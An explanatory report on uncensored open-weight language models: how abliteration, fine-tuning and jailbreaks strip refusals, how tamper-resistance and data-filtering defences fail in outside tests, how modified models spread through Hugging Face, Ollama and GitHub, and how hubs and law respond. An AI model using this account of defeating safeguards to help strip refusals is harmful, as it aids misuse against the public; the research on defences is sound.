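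Defenses against fine-tuning leave other routes open. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes attacks that got models protected by TAR or SEAM to answer between 16% and 96% of harmful requests without any fine-tuning, up from mostly below 10%. The higher figures count a request as answered if any of many variations of the attack succeeded, so a single shared model would probably answer fewer. Kuo and colleagues also developed extra training against abliteration, which lowered the success rates by 10% to 20%.

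The defences also do badly against fine-tuning, which they were built to resist. Hossain and colleagues tested seven of them on three eight-billion-parameter models, and none held up against all the attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and made no difference on the other two. A version of Llama 3 released by TAR's developers did somewhat better, but it scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, against about 45% for the ordinary model. Part of that drop came from failures to answer in the requested format, but the model also got more questions wrong. Few developers would accept such a loss for a modest gain in resistance.

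The defences worked better when the researchers weakened the attack by using less training and making only a small share of the examples harmful. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut the score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07, but on another only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, scores stayed at 0.82 or higher even with the tuned defences. Training of this kind might therefore protect someone who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose and accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but it does little to stop a hobbyist who wants to remove the refusals.

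Researchers often measure the strength of a defence by how many fine-tuning steps, or small adjustments of the weights, it takes to break it. Inventors have often reported that their defences last for thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Hossain and colleagues, citing a review by Casper and colleagues, note that in tests by other people the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps. One attack is enough to break a defence, and its inventor has less reason than an outsider to keep looking for one.

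### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

The alternative is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. A hobbyist who abliterates such a model removes its refusals, but the model still knows little about the subject. This protects against misuse that requires specialist knowledge, but does little about hateful text or erotic role-play, which don't require it.

O'Brien and colleagues carried out the best-known test of this idea. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from unfiltered text. For the others, they used automatic filters to remove documents related to biological threats, and the strictest version discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models' general abilities didn't suffer, but they did much worse than the unfiltered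 model on a test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. In one format, they scored no better than chance.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about the subject, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a defence that the researchers had applied after pretraining. They also trained models on false information about biological threats, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering and sometimes raised the models' scores.

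O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't many. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment to run thousands, at little extra cost. They put more weight on the difficulty of getting good training material. Experts spent more than $200,000 on the dataset and tests that the study used, and real weapons information should be harder to collect. The argument is plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much material an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

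Later studies have tried to remove dangerous knowledge more thoroughly. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. For whole-document filtering, the figure was only about 30 times. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as it did after unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. With whole-document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much. The model could still learn to refuse medical questions, which eases the worry that a model has to understand a danger in order to decline it.

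In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by also pushing the model away from medical knowledge during pretraining. Their one-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. These gains are large, but the inventors of the defences measured them on small models, using attacks they chose themselves.

Outside tests of filtering have been less encouraging. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) retested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Without modification, the unfiltered model needed 125 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the questions it was training on, and the strictly filtered model needed 150. When the researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form that left its answers unchanged, it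 learned as quickly as the unfiltered model. The same kind of change could also make the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one. The researchers also prove mathematically that removing information from a model cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning.

Rosati and colleagues call the earlier resistance "simply artifacts" of how the weights were written, which is stronger than their experiment supports. They ran each test only three times, for 293 updates, and they acknowledge that their conclusion applies to those runs. The filtered model still scored somewhat lower on questions it hadn't trained on (54% compared with 60%), though the results varied a lot between runs. The retest makes the figure of 10,000 steps look like a result for one kind of attack rather than a general measure of how long the protection lasts, but it doesn't show that filtering is useless.

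Filtering may be even less durable in models that process biological data instead of language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving out viral proteins made models worse at related tasks, but that fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. Larger models needed more computing, but the study puts one full run at only about $50. The researchers already had the excluded data, so they didn't have to pay to collect it, a cost that is central to O'Brien and colleagues' argument.

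Cybersecurity is difficult for a different reason, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge. This appears to be hard, since by Moonshot's own figures Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its skill at exploiting vulnerabilities after the company removed cybersecurity data.

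Someone can also make up for a filtered model's missing knowledge without any training, by including the information with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had it. Adding a defence that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A hobbyist who connects a filtered model to a web search tool could therefore give it some of the information its developer left out.

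O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, since a person who can find the information through a search tool could read it without help. Their test can't settle whether that is right, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The results show that a filtered model can find an answer in a passage, but not whether it can explain a difficult paper to someone who couldn't follow it alone, which is where a model would be most likely to add something.

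## Where modified models are shared and what the hubs do about it

Hobbyists share most uncensored models on Hugging Face, but people often get them from someone other than the hobbyist who removed the refusals. Other volunteers make smaller copies that run on ordinary computers, and software developers build those copies into chatbots, hacking tools and other programs. The most detailed account of how these models spread is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), an analysis by the AI security firm 10a Labs of uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026.

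### From uploader to repackager to application

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found that uncensored models most often have about eight billion parameters, which take up roughly 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Many home graphics cards can't hold that much. After a hobbyist uploads such a model, a repackager typically downloads it, quantizes it to smaller sizes and uploads the results from a separate account, often in GGUF, a file format designed for home computers. Someone may then add a copy to the online registry of Ollama, a program that runs models locally. A developer can download that copy with a single command and build an application on it. People who use the application may not know who altered the model, or that anyone did.

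10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. At least 1,055 accounts made originals and at least 1,011 made copies. Only 24% of the accounts that made originals also made copies, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinated. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model, while the remaining originals averaged fewer than two.

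Making copies is much more concentrated than making originals. Most producers (61%) published a single model, while three repackaging accounts made 52% of all the copies. The largest account made 36%. It has taken public requests in roughly 3,000 discussions, so its output partly reflects what users ask for. Another of the three belongs to a student who has published more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted only 364 as uncensored copies.

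Ordinary models spread in the same way. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct descendants, five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were quantized copies. Hobbyists who upload an uncensored model therefore don't need to set up a distribution network, because the site already has one.

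The release of Heretic in November 2025 increased the supply. Producers made about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before it and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Heretic accounted for 54% of the new originals in early 2026. The number of producers also grew, from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. But Heretic doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. If its share was about 54% throughout, producers were making around 155 models a month without it, well above the earlier average. Some of those may be unlabelled Heretic models, since 21% of originals had no indication of the technique used.

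10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, and found 1,643 projects that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity and document-processing tools 16% each. An AI classifier labelled 411 of the projects (25%) explicitly malicious, meaning they were for hacking, fraud or writing malware, or for content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The last category is broad enough to include a legal erotic chatbot, and nobody checked the labels by hand. The projects have about seven stars each on average (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark), so most of them probably have few users.

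The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, and coincided with improvements in Ollama. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of the projects, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. 10a Labs concludes that ease of installation influences developers more than the number of models available. The timing fits that conclusion, but 10a Labs doesn't compare these projects with applications built on ordinary models, which may have been increasing at the same rate.

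Eric Hartford's Dolphin models power 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama lists them by default. One GitHub user built two hacking tools on a Dolphin model without modifying it further. The tools were malicious because of the instructions the user wrote for the model, the software connected to it and the interface design. Another 110 projects refer to the messaging app Telegram, where people can chat with an uncensored model without installing anything.

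### Venice.ai

Companies use the same network. Venice.ai sells access to 144 AI models, including mainstream ones such as Claude and Gemini and others it advertises as uncensored. It commissioned Hartford, working as a contractor rather than a hobbyist, to make a Dolphin version of a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Venice.ai reports that this version refuses 2.2% of test requests.

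Volunteers then made 73 copies of the model on Hugging Face, as they do with hobbyists' models. On GitHub, 77 projects use either the model or Venice.ai's service, and at least one of those projects imitates WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. Venice.ai also uses hobbyists' models, selling access to a version of one of Z.ai's smaller models that somebody altered with Heretic.

Other businesses run on uncensored models they did not commission. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 52 such web applications in AI-tool directories. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

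### Why the counts differ

Published counts of uncensored models on Hugging Face vary by a factor of more than three. In addition to 10a Labs' figures, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 11,598 models, Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories (the folders in which the site stores models), and Stokel-Walker (2026) reported more than 6,500 in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

| Source | Count | What it includes | When |
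|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Repositories of models whose refusals the uploader removed | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| 10a Labs | 8,164 | Compressed copies of uncensored models | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Repositories that match words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay", copies included | Up to 9 September 2025 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 11,598 | Models without proper safeguards, including some that never had any | Published in August 2025 |
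| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | July 2026 |

Much of the difference between Sokhansanj's count of 8,608 repositories and 10a Labs' 3,471 comes from counting copies. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals once can fill six repositories with the result and five quantized versions of it. More than half of Sokhansanj's repositories use GGUF, so the number of separately altered models is probably much closer to 3,471 than to 8,608. Even the 3,471 are repositories, and some of them may contain nearly identical weights.

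Download totals also depend on which models a study includes. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counts any model without proper safeguards, including Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained model that was never trained to refuse. That model had more than 19 million downloads, the most in the study. Including it makes sense for studying what criminals can use, but its downloads don't measure how active hobbyists are.

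The search methods wrongly include some models and miss others. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for keywords, including "roleplay" and "unlock". This would pick up role-play models whose makers never meant to weaken refusals, and miss an uncensored model with a bland name. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* started with 1,218 models already labelled as uncensored and used a machine-learning system to find others through their links, such as a shared base model or training set. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 of the models it found, and all were uncensored. That result is still consistent with an error rate of about 3%, and the test doesn't measure how many models the method missed.

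10a Labs had GPT-5 sort 17,727 search results, and GPT-5 rejected 30% as false hits. The firm didn't measure how often GPT-5 was wrong. Its GitHub search was also incomplete, because the site returns at most 1,000 results per query. The difference between the 229 GitHub applications in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* and 10a Labs' 1,643 can't be read as a measure of growth, because of that limit and because the two counts came from different searches.

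Download figures are even harder to interpret. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models by September 2025, but had no data for about a tenth of the repositories. Models from twenty accounts received 85.8% of those downloads. By comparison, one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. The uncensored repositories made up about 0.4% of the models on the site.

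Download counts don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts at most one download per user, model and day, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which had access to the company's internal records. Someone who loads the same model onto a newly rented machine every day for a month therefore adds thirty downloads. Automated software can add many more, and the paper gives the example of a program whose routine tests keep fetching an old model that hardly anyone uses. Conversely, a thousand people might use a chatbot that runs on a single downloaded copy. The 43.1 million downloads show that the models circulate widely, but they could come from a few hundred thousand people or from several million.

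### Hugging Face's rules and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy focuses on an upload's purpose. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. The policy also bans sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows, and any sexual content involving minors. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that the company built its rules around consent because the law on AI and people's images was still unsettled.

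Hugging Face can delete content and suspend or close accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. It can also ask an uploader to restrict who can download the files or to add a "not for all audiences" tag, which makes visitors click through a warning.

None of the quoted wording bans a model simply because it no longer refuses requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* treats uploading uncensored models as a breach of the policy, but the wording better fits Stokel-Walker's point that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean someone designed it for attacks. A clause that seems to apply to users in Australia may be stricter, because it requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. It's hard to see how someone who removes a model's refusals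 and publishes the result has done that.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 that was described in its name as abliterated for offensive cyber. A month later, Stokel-Walker found another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same uploader still on the site, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. If the two models behave alike, the removal mostly affected how the uploader could advertise. But Stokel-Walker also found other models still on the site that were openly marketed for offensive hacking, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by having it write ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer when he asked why it had removed one and not the others.

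The company may not have looked at the others. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that Hugging Face doesn't check in advance whether uploaded models still refuse harmful requests, and steps in only when users report a model. Checking every upload would be a large job on a site with more than three million models, but searching for a phrase such as "offensive cyber" would take little work.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he considered offering finished models to everyone a different matter. Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made abliteration possible, said he felt torn about whether the site should allow such models.

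The removal came a month after Hugging Face agreed to be bought by Nvidia. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reported the agreement on 3 September, along with Nvidia's promise to keep the platform open and not to require its hardware. Some users suspected that Nvidia would restrict the site, but Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* cites a security publication that found no evidence linking the GLM-5.3 removal to Nvidia. Nvidia also has a commercial reason not to restrict the models, since people buy its chips to run them. Even so, bloggers urged people to save their favourite models, including GLM-5.3, to their own drives.

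GitHub, which hosts Heretic and many of the applications, has a narrower rule on AI tools. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects that encourage or support the use of AI to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. Moderators consider context, including how a project's makers configure and market it. The ban doesn't include hacking tools, which GitHub has to judge under its other rules, and it doesn't obviously cover Heretic, which doesn't promote any particular use.

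### Deleting originals or acting against repackagers

Deleting a hobbyist's upload leaves the copies in other people's accounts, in other formats, and sometimes on other sites. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that a third of the uncensored models it had identified on Hugging Face had also spread to at least one of five other major platforms. A developer whose application uses a copy on Ollama might not notice that the original is gone.

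Hugging Face could delete more of the copies than it seems to. Laufer and colleagues reconstructed family trees of models because many uploaders label a model with the name of the one it came from. When Hugging Face removes a model, it could use those labels to find and review the models derived from it on its own site. Uploaders could respond by leaving the labels out, but that would also make their copies harder to find.

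10a Labs suggests focusing on repackagers instead of producers, because a few repackagers account for much of the supply. It calls repackaging "the ecosystem's narrowest point". Persuading three accounts to stop copying uncensored models would be far easier than policing more than a thousand producers.

The case for closing the three accounts is weaker than the 52% figure makes it look. Without their copies, about 3,960 would remain, still more than one per original. Free software can also quantize models automatically, so other accounts could take over the requests. The three accounts dominate because they have efficient systems and have been doing this for a long time, and neither advantage is hard to replace. Closing them would also hurt people who have nothing to do with uncensored models. Closing the student's account, for instance, would remove more than 25,000 other models.

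There has already been a partial test of what removing a repackager achieves. After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest repackaging account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face. The account had published 936 compressed copies, 11% of the total. 10a Labs says that these persist elsewhere as further copies, but it doesn't report how many it found or whether Hugging Face or the owner closed the account. Counting how many of the 936 were still easy to get a few months later would show the effect of the removal much better than the 52% figure does.

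Ollama's registry may be a better place to act. If developers mostly use whatever is easiest to install, dropping a few uncensored models from the default list would affect more new applications than removing hundreds of rarely used files from Hugging Face. The Dolphin models are behind 499 of the applications that 10a Labs found. Existing installations would keep working, and a determined developer could still get the files elsewhere. The change would mainly affect developers who chose Dolphin for convenience, who may include many makers of document tools. Few of these developers are likely to be dangerous, so a large drop in the number of applications might mean only a small drop in harm.

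A hub can most easily slow a model's spread in the first hours after upload, before anyone has copied it. Users usually report models later. Checking models before publishing them would be more effective, but the hub would first have to decide that a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests breaks its rules, and then test many uploads to see whether they refuse.

### Undressing tools and other image models

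The clearest evidence of harm concerns images. Someone who wants to hurt a person with a text model's instructions usually has to carry them out, which may be difficult. A fake nude picture of a real woman harms her as soon as someone makes and shares it, and she is easy to identify. Most image tools get this ability from small add-on files, called LoRAs, rather than from the removal of refusals. Hobbyists train each LoRA to make an image model produce a particular person or style. These tools are therefore better evidence about how hubs enforce their rules than about abliteration.

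Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, an investigation from June 2026, found one user with more than a dozen LoRAs for making fake nude images of prominent figures in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a leading American judge. Judging by the filenames, the tools were meant for an image model that people mostly use for pornography. None had an age check. Hugging Face can't claim to be unsure of the uploader's purpose in this case, as it might with an abliterated text model, because the tools have no plausible innocent use and its policy clearly forbids them.

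Hugging Face had also been warned the year before, when Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities. 404 Media investigated at around the same time, and together the two outlets found hundreds of such tools. Hugging Face removed some of them. A year later, new tools had appeared, and most of the users from Transformer's first investigation still had accounts, though some or all of their content was gone.

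Civitai, a site for sharing image models, took a stricter line. In May 2025 it changed its policy on models that recreate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Its reporter used a list of the deleted models from researchers at the University of Zurich and found that people had uploaded many of them again to Hugging Face. Civitai's ban still seems to have made a real difference, because if about 5,000 models reappeared, some 45,000 did not, at least on the largest alternative site. Others may have moved to places where the reporter didn't look. The ban would have made a bigger difference if Hugging Face had enforced its own rules.

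Hugging Face also runs some of the tools on its own servers, through a feature called Spaces that lets people upload a program for anyone to use on a web page. *Unmoderated by Design*, a report by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found free Spaces that would undress a person in an uploaded photograph. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, in June 2026 the researchers asked nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did.

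They then set up an image-editing Space that recorded requests without producing any images. In a week it received 1,081 submissions, and 73% of them were sexual, although the Space's description didn't suggest it was for adult content. Most of the sexual requests asked it to undress the person in the picture, and 95% of the people pictured were women. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor, or about 53 requests. A few people may have sent many of the requests, and users may have come to this Space because other Spaces had refused their requests, so the percentages don't describe Hugging Face's users in general. But real requests to a public tool are stronger evidence of attempted misuse than most research on text models can offer.

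Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited checked the images they produced. This is much easier to fix than the spread of downloaded weights, because Spaces run on Hugging Face's own machines, so the company can filter their output or switch them off. Filters already exist, and when Laufer and colleagues collected their data, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face detected explicit images.

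### Malware in downloaded models

People who download uncensored models also risk infecting their own devices with malware. Some weight formats can contain code that runs when a user opens the file, and some models come with separate scripts that the user has to run. An attacker can hide malware in either. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, warns that models on Hugging Face sometimes contain viruses or other code that could damage a device. Hugging Face has the security company Protect AI scan uploads, and users can see the results before they download, but a scan can miss malware that is new or well hidden.

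GGUF files are safer in this respect because they hold weights and settings rather than a program, although an attacker might still exploit a bug in the software that reads them. This gives users a reason to prefer a GGUF copy of a model to an original in an older format. Using a GGUF copy doesn't protect anyone who installs an unfamiliar application to run it.

Removing refusals does not itself make a file more likely to contain malware, but users of uncensored models often get them from anonymous accounts. Someone who wants a model for embarrassing or illegal purposes may also be slow to report that it infected their computer. Users often have little information about a model before they download it. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of all models on Hugging Face had no model card, the page on which an uploader explains what a model is and how they made it.

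### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them. Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, but the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating them as one only if the modification took more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Hobbyists who remove refusals fall far below that threshold, because abliteration takes almost no computing power and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes a tiny fraction of that amount. The rule seems designed for companies that substantially rebuild a model.

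Licences are another possible restriction, since many developers publish weights under terms that prohibit certain uses. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that at least 25.5% of the open uncensored models behind the web applications it studied were used in breach of their licences. Laufer and colleagues noticed that licences tend to become more permissive as models pass from one uploader to the next, sometimes in ways that depart from the original terms. A developer could complain to a hub, but would first have to find the copies, and it isn't settled whether copyright protects model weights.

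Lawmakers have acted more directly on undressing tools. In the United States and the United Kingdom it is illegal to share sexual images of people without their consent, and the United Kingdom and some American states also prohibit making them. When Transformer published its investigation in June 2026, neither country had a ban in force on distributing the tools, though the British parliament had passed one. The European Union has gone further by amending the AI Act to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It's less clear how the ban applies to a hub that hosts a LoRA, which does nothing until a user combines it with an image model that may be on another site.

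None of these bans would have covered the abliterated models demonstrated to members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, because the bans apply to tools with a single illegal purpose and those models answer requests of every kind. To restrict such models, Congress would have to choose between the hobbyists who alter them, the hubs that host them and the people who misuse them. Hubs are the easiest to find and regulate, and the British law on undressing tools is a precedent for targeting distribution. But a rule for hubs would have to specify how much a model must refuse before a site can host it, and many ordinary open-weight models, including pretrained ones that weren't trained to refuse, might not qualify.

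## What removing refusals adds to a model's real capability

Removing refusals makes a model more willing to try what someone asks, but the model may still answer badly. Other evidence is needed to show whether it has also become more capable, meaning able to do more when it tries, or whether the person using it can do anything new.

Defenders of uncensored models argue that hobbyists add access but no ability, because removing refusals only unlocks knowledge the base model already had. This is close to true, but access can matter a great deal, and the argument ignores what else a person could have used.

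### Testing the argument that removal adds nothing

There is good evidence that removing refusals does not add to a model's knowledge. For *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, the research organisation FAR.AI removed refusals from Llama 3 models with between one billion and 405 billion parameters, using fine-tuning on all of them and abliteration on all but the largest. It tested the models before and after with multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. The questions are harmless in themselves, so even unaltered models rarely refuse them. FAR.AI also checked which of the four options each model rated most probable, which gives an answer even when the model is about to refuse. On biology, accuracy rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing refusals made no significant difference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern. However, both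 families date from 2024, and picking the right option from four is much easier than writing a workable plan.

The claim that removing refusals only unlocks knowledge a model already has holds for abliteration and light fine-tuning, but gets weaker as the training gets heavier. Abliteration adds no new information to a model, while fine-tuning does, because the training examples contain answers as well as requests. FAR.AI used 51 harmful requests with full answers, which is far too few to teach much biology. Training on a large collection of expert answers teaches the model as well as unlocking it, and OpenAI's researchers did this on purpose. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-120b both to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and they credit its higher scores partly to each.

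Even if both premises hold, removing refusals gives people access to capabilities the model already has. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, so anyone who asked plainly could not use its knowledge. The version they trained scored above their rough baseline of 20% for human experts. How much this access matters depends on whether people could already get the same help elsewhere.

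### What an 80% compliance rate measures

Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested published models by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the requests and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. They cover criminal instructions, phishing scripts, election disinformation and content that would break Chinese or EU rules. All but three are plain requests, so the result mostly reflects the models rather than clever wording.

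Compliance varied by model and type of request. Among the five unmodified models, a smaller one that DeepSeek had trained on its flagship's output complied with 39% of requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Some of the unmodified models' highest compliance rates were on requests that Chinese regulations forbid, such as those touching on social stability, so part of their 19.2% average reflects disagreement about what is unsafe. In the category that includes help with fraud, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75% after modification.

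GPT-5 sorted the responses into six categories. Sokhansanj checked 300 of them by hand and agreed with GPT-5 about whether the model had complied in 99.7% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B, which was also considered as a grader, agreed with the human labels in only 68.3%. Compliance rates can depend on the grader, so they are hard to compare across studies even when the requests are similar.

Sokhansanj counted a response as compliance if it answered the request fully or partly, and didn't test whether the answers were correct. Correctness hardly matters for an election hoax, which only has to be persuasive, but it matters a lot for technical instructions, where a model that confidently describes a procedure that doesn't work still counts as complying. The Financial Times' test of a stripped Llama 3.3 has the same limit. The altered model answered a question about the lethal dose of ricin that the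 original wouldn't discuss, but the article in The Irish Times doesn't report whether the answer was right.

A modified model can be highly compliant without being competent, as comparisons by size show most clearly. Sokhansanj found no systematic link between the size of a modified model and its compliance. The sixth most compliant had about 14 billion parameters, fewer than many models that refused more often. In FAR.AI's tests, though, accuracy rose steadily with size. A small uncensored model that runs on a laptop can comply as often as one fifty times larger while giving much less accurate answers, and a beginner may not be able to tell this from their tone.

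### What removal costs in general ability

Removing refusals can damage a model. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, FAR.AI asked the altered models 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate the answers. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models, while abliterated models did about as well as the originals. The multiple-choice tests had shown no loss from either method.

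More careful training avoids most of this damage. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, and rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. After mild adjustments to the training settings, the model refused almost none of these requests and kept its scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Hobbyists may not match this result, because OpenAI has better engineers and equipment, and TamperBench showed that fine-tuning can badly hurt a small model when nobody limits the side effects.

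Sokhansanj's tests of published models found only slight, obvious damage. About 2.6% of the modified models' responses were nonsense, such as endlessly repeated words, and another 0.6% were errors. The unmodified models produced neither. The tests all used short questions, so they could miss damage that builds up over a long task. On the available evidence, abliteration does little harm to a model's abilities and doesn't add any.

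### Marginal uplift and the alternatives

Marginal uplift is how much more a person achieves with a tool than with the best available alternative. A search engine is the most obvious alternative to an uncensored model. Toxicology reference works list lethal doses, so a correct answer to the Financial Times' question about ricin would have saved the reader a few minutes of searching. A search engine is less useful to someone who doesn't know what to search for or can't understand the results.

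Another alternative is to prompt the original model in a way that gets around its refusals. Some of the open-weight models that Wallace and colleagues compared with gpt-oss also refused questions about biological threats, but the researchers got answers with jailbreaks and repeated attempts. Safeguards on closed services don't seem to be much of an obstacle either. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses. These were self-reports, and the participants may have been asking for milder things than a would-be poisoner would.

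People can also use a pretrained model that never learned to refuse, but these are poor assistants. Better alternatives to abliterated models are assistants whose developers trained them to refuse very little. When a strong one is available, abliterating another model of the same quality gives people nothing they couldn't already get.

A hypothetical example shows how much the alternatives to a model matter. Suppose a fraudster wants to write a convincing scam letter and a hacker wants to break into a poorly defended server. Both try an open-weight model first and use a search engine if it refuses. The original model answers 20% of their requests and the uncensored version answers 80%, so compliance quadruples for both.

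| All figures invented | Scam letter | Break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with a search engine | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of success when the model answers | 55% | 60% |
| Overall chance with the original model | 51% | 20% |
| Overall chance with the uncensored model | 54% | 50% |
| Gain from removing refusals | 3 points | 30 points |

The gain from removing refusals is the rise in compliance multiplied by how much more the model helps than a search engine does. For the scam letter, that is 0.6 × 5, or 3 points, because the web is already full of scam letters to copy. For the break-in, it is 0.6 × 50, or 30 points.

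The second figure is sensitive to how often the original model refuses, however. If the burglar learns to reword his requests so that the original model answers 70% of them, his chance of success with it rises to 45%, and removing refusals adds only 5 percentage points. Removing refusals can also lower his chance of success if the model's answers are worse than the search results and he can't spot the mistakes.

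Researchers can measure compliance in an afternoon by sending requests and counting answers. Measuring how much better people do with a model's help than without it takes expert-level tests or months of work with volunteers. This is probably why discussions of uncensored models mention compliance rates much more often, although what removing refusals adds depends on both how often the model answers and how much its answers help.

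### Larger models have more to unlock

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* measures a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it answers by its accuracy on related multiple-choice questions. The "safety gap" is the change in this number after someone removes the safeguards. For most of the original Llama 3 models, the number stayed below 0.05 regardless of size because they refused nearly every dangerous request. After FAR.AI removed the refusals, models complied with up to 95% of dangerous requests, and the gap was wider for larger models.

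The widening follows almost directly from multiplying compliance by accuracy. At 95% compliance, a model with 55% accuracy scores about 0.52 and one with 85% accuracy scores about 0.81. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter right and score about 0.24. The score is useful for comparing models, but 0.81 doesn't mean that a model gives good help with 81% of dangerous requests.

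FAR.AI acknowledges that the number may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. The number compares each model only with its unaltered version, not with search engines or jailbreaks. It is based on only two model families, and FAR.AI had to fine-tune a compressed copy of the largest model.

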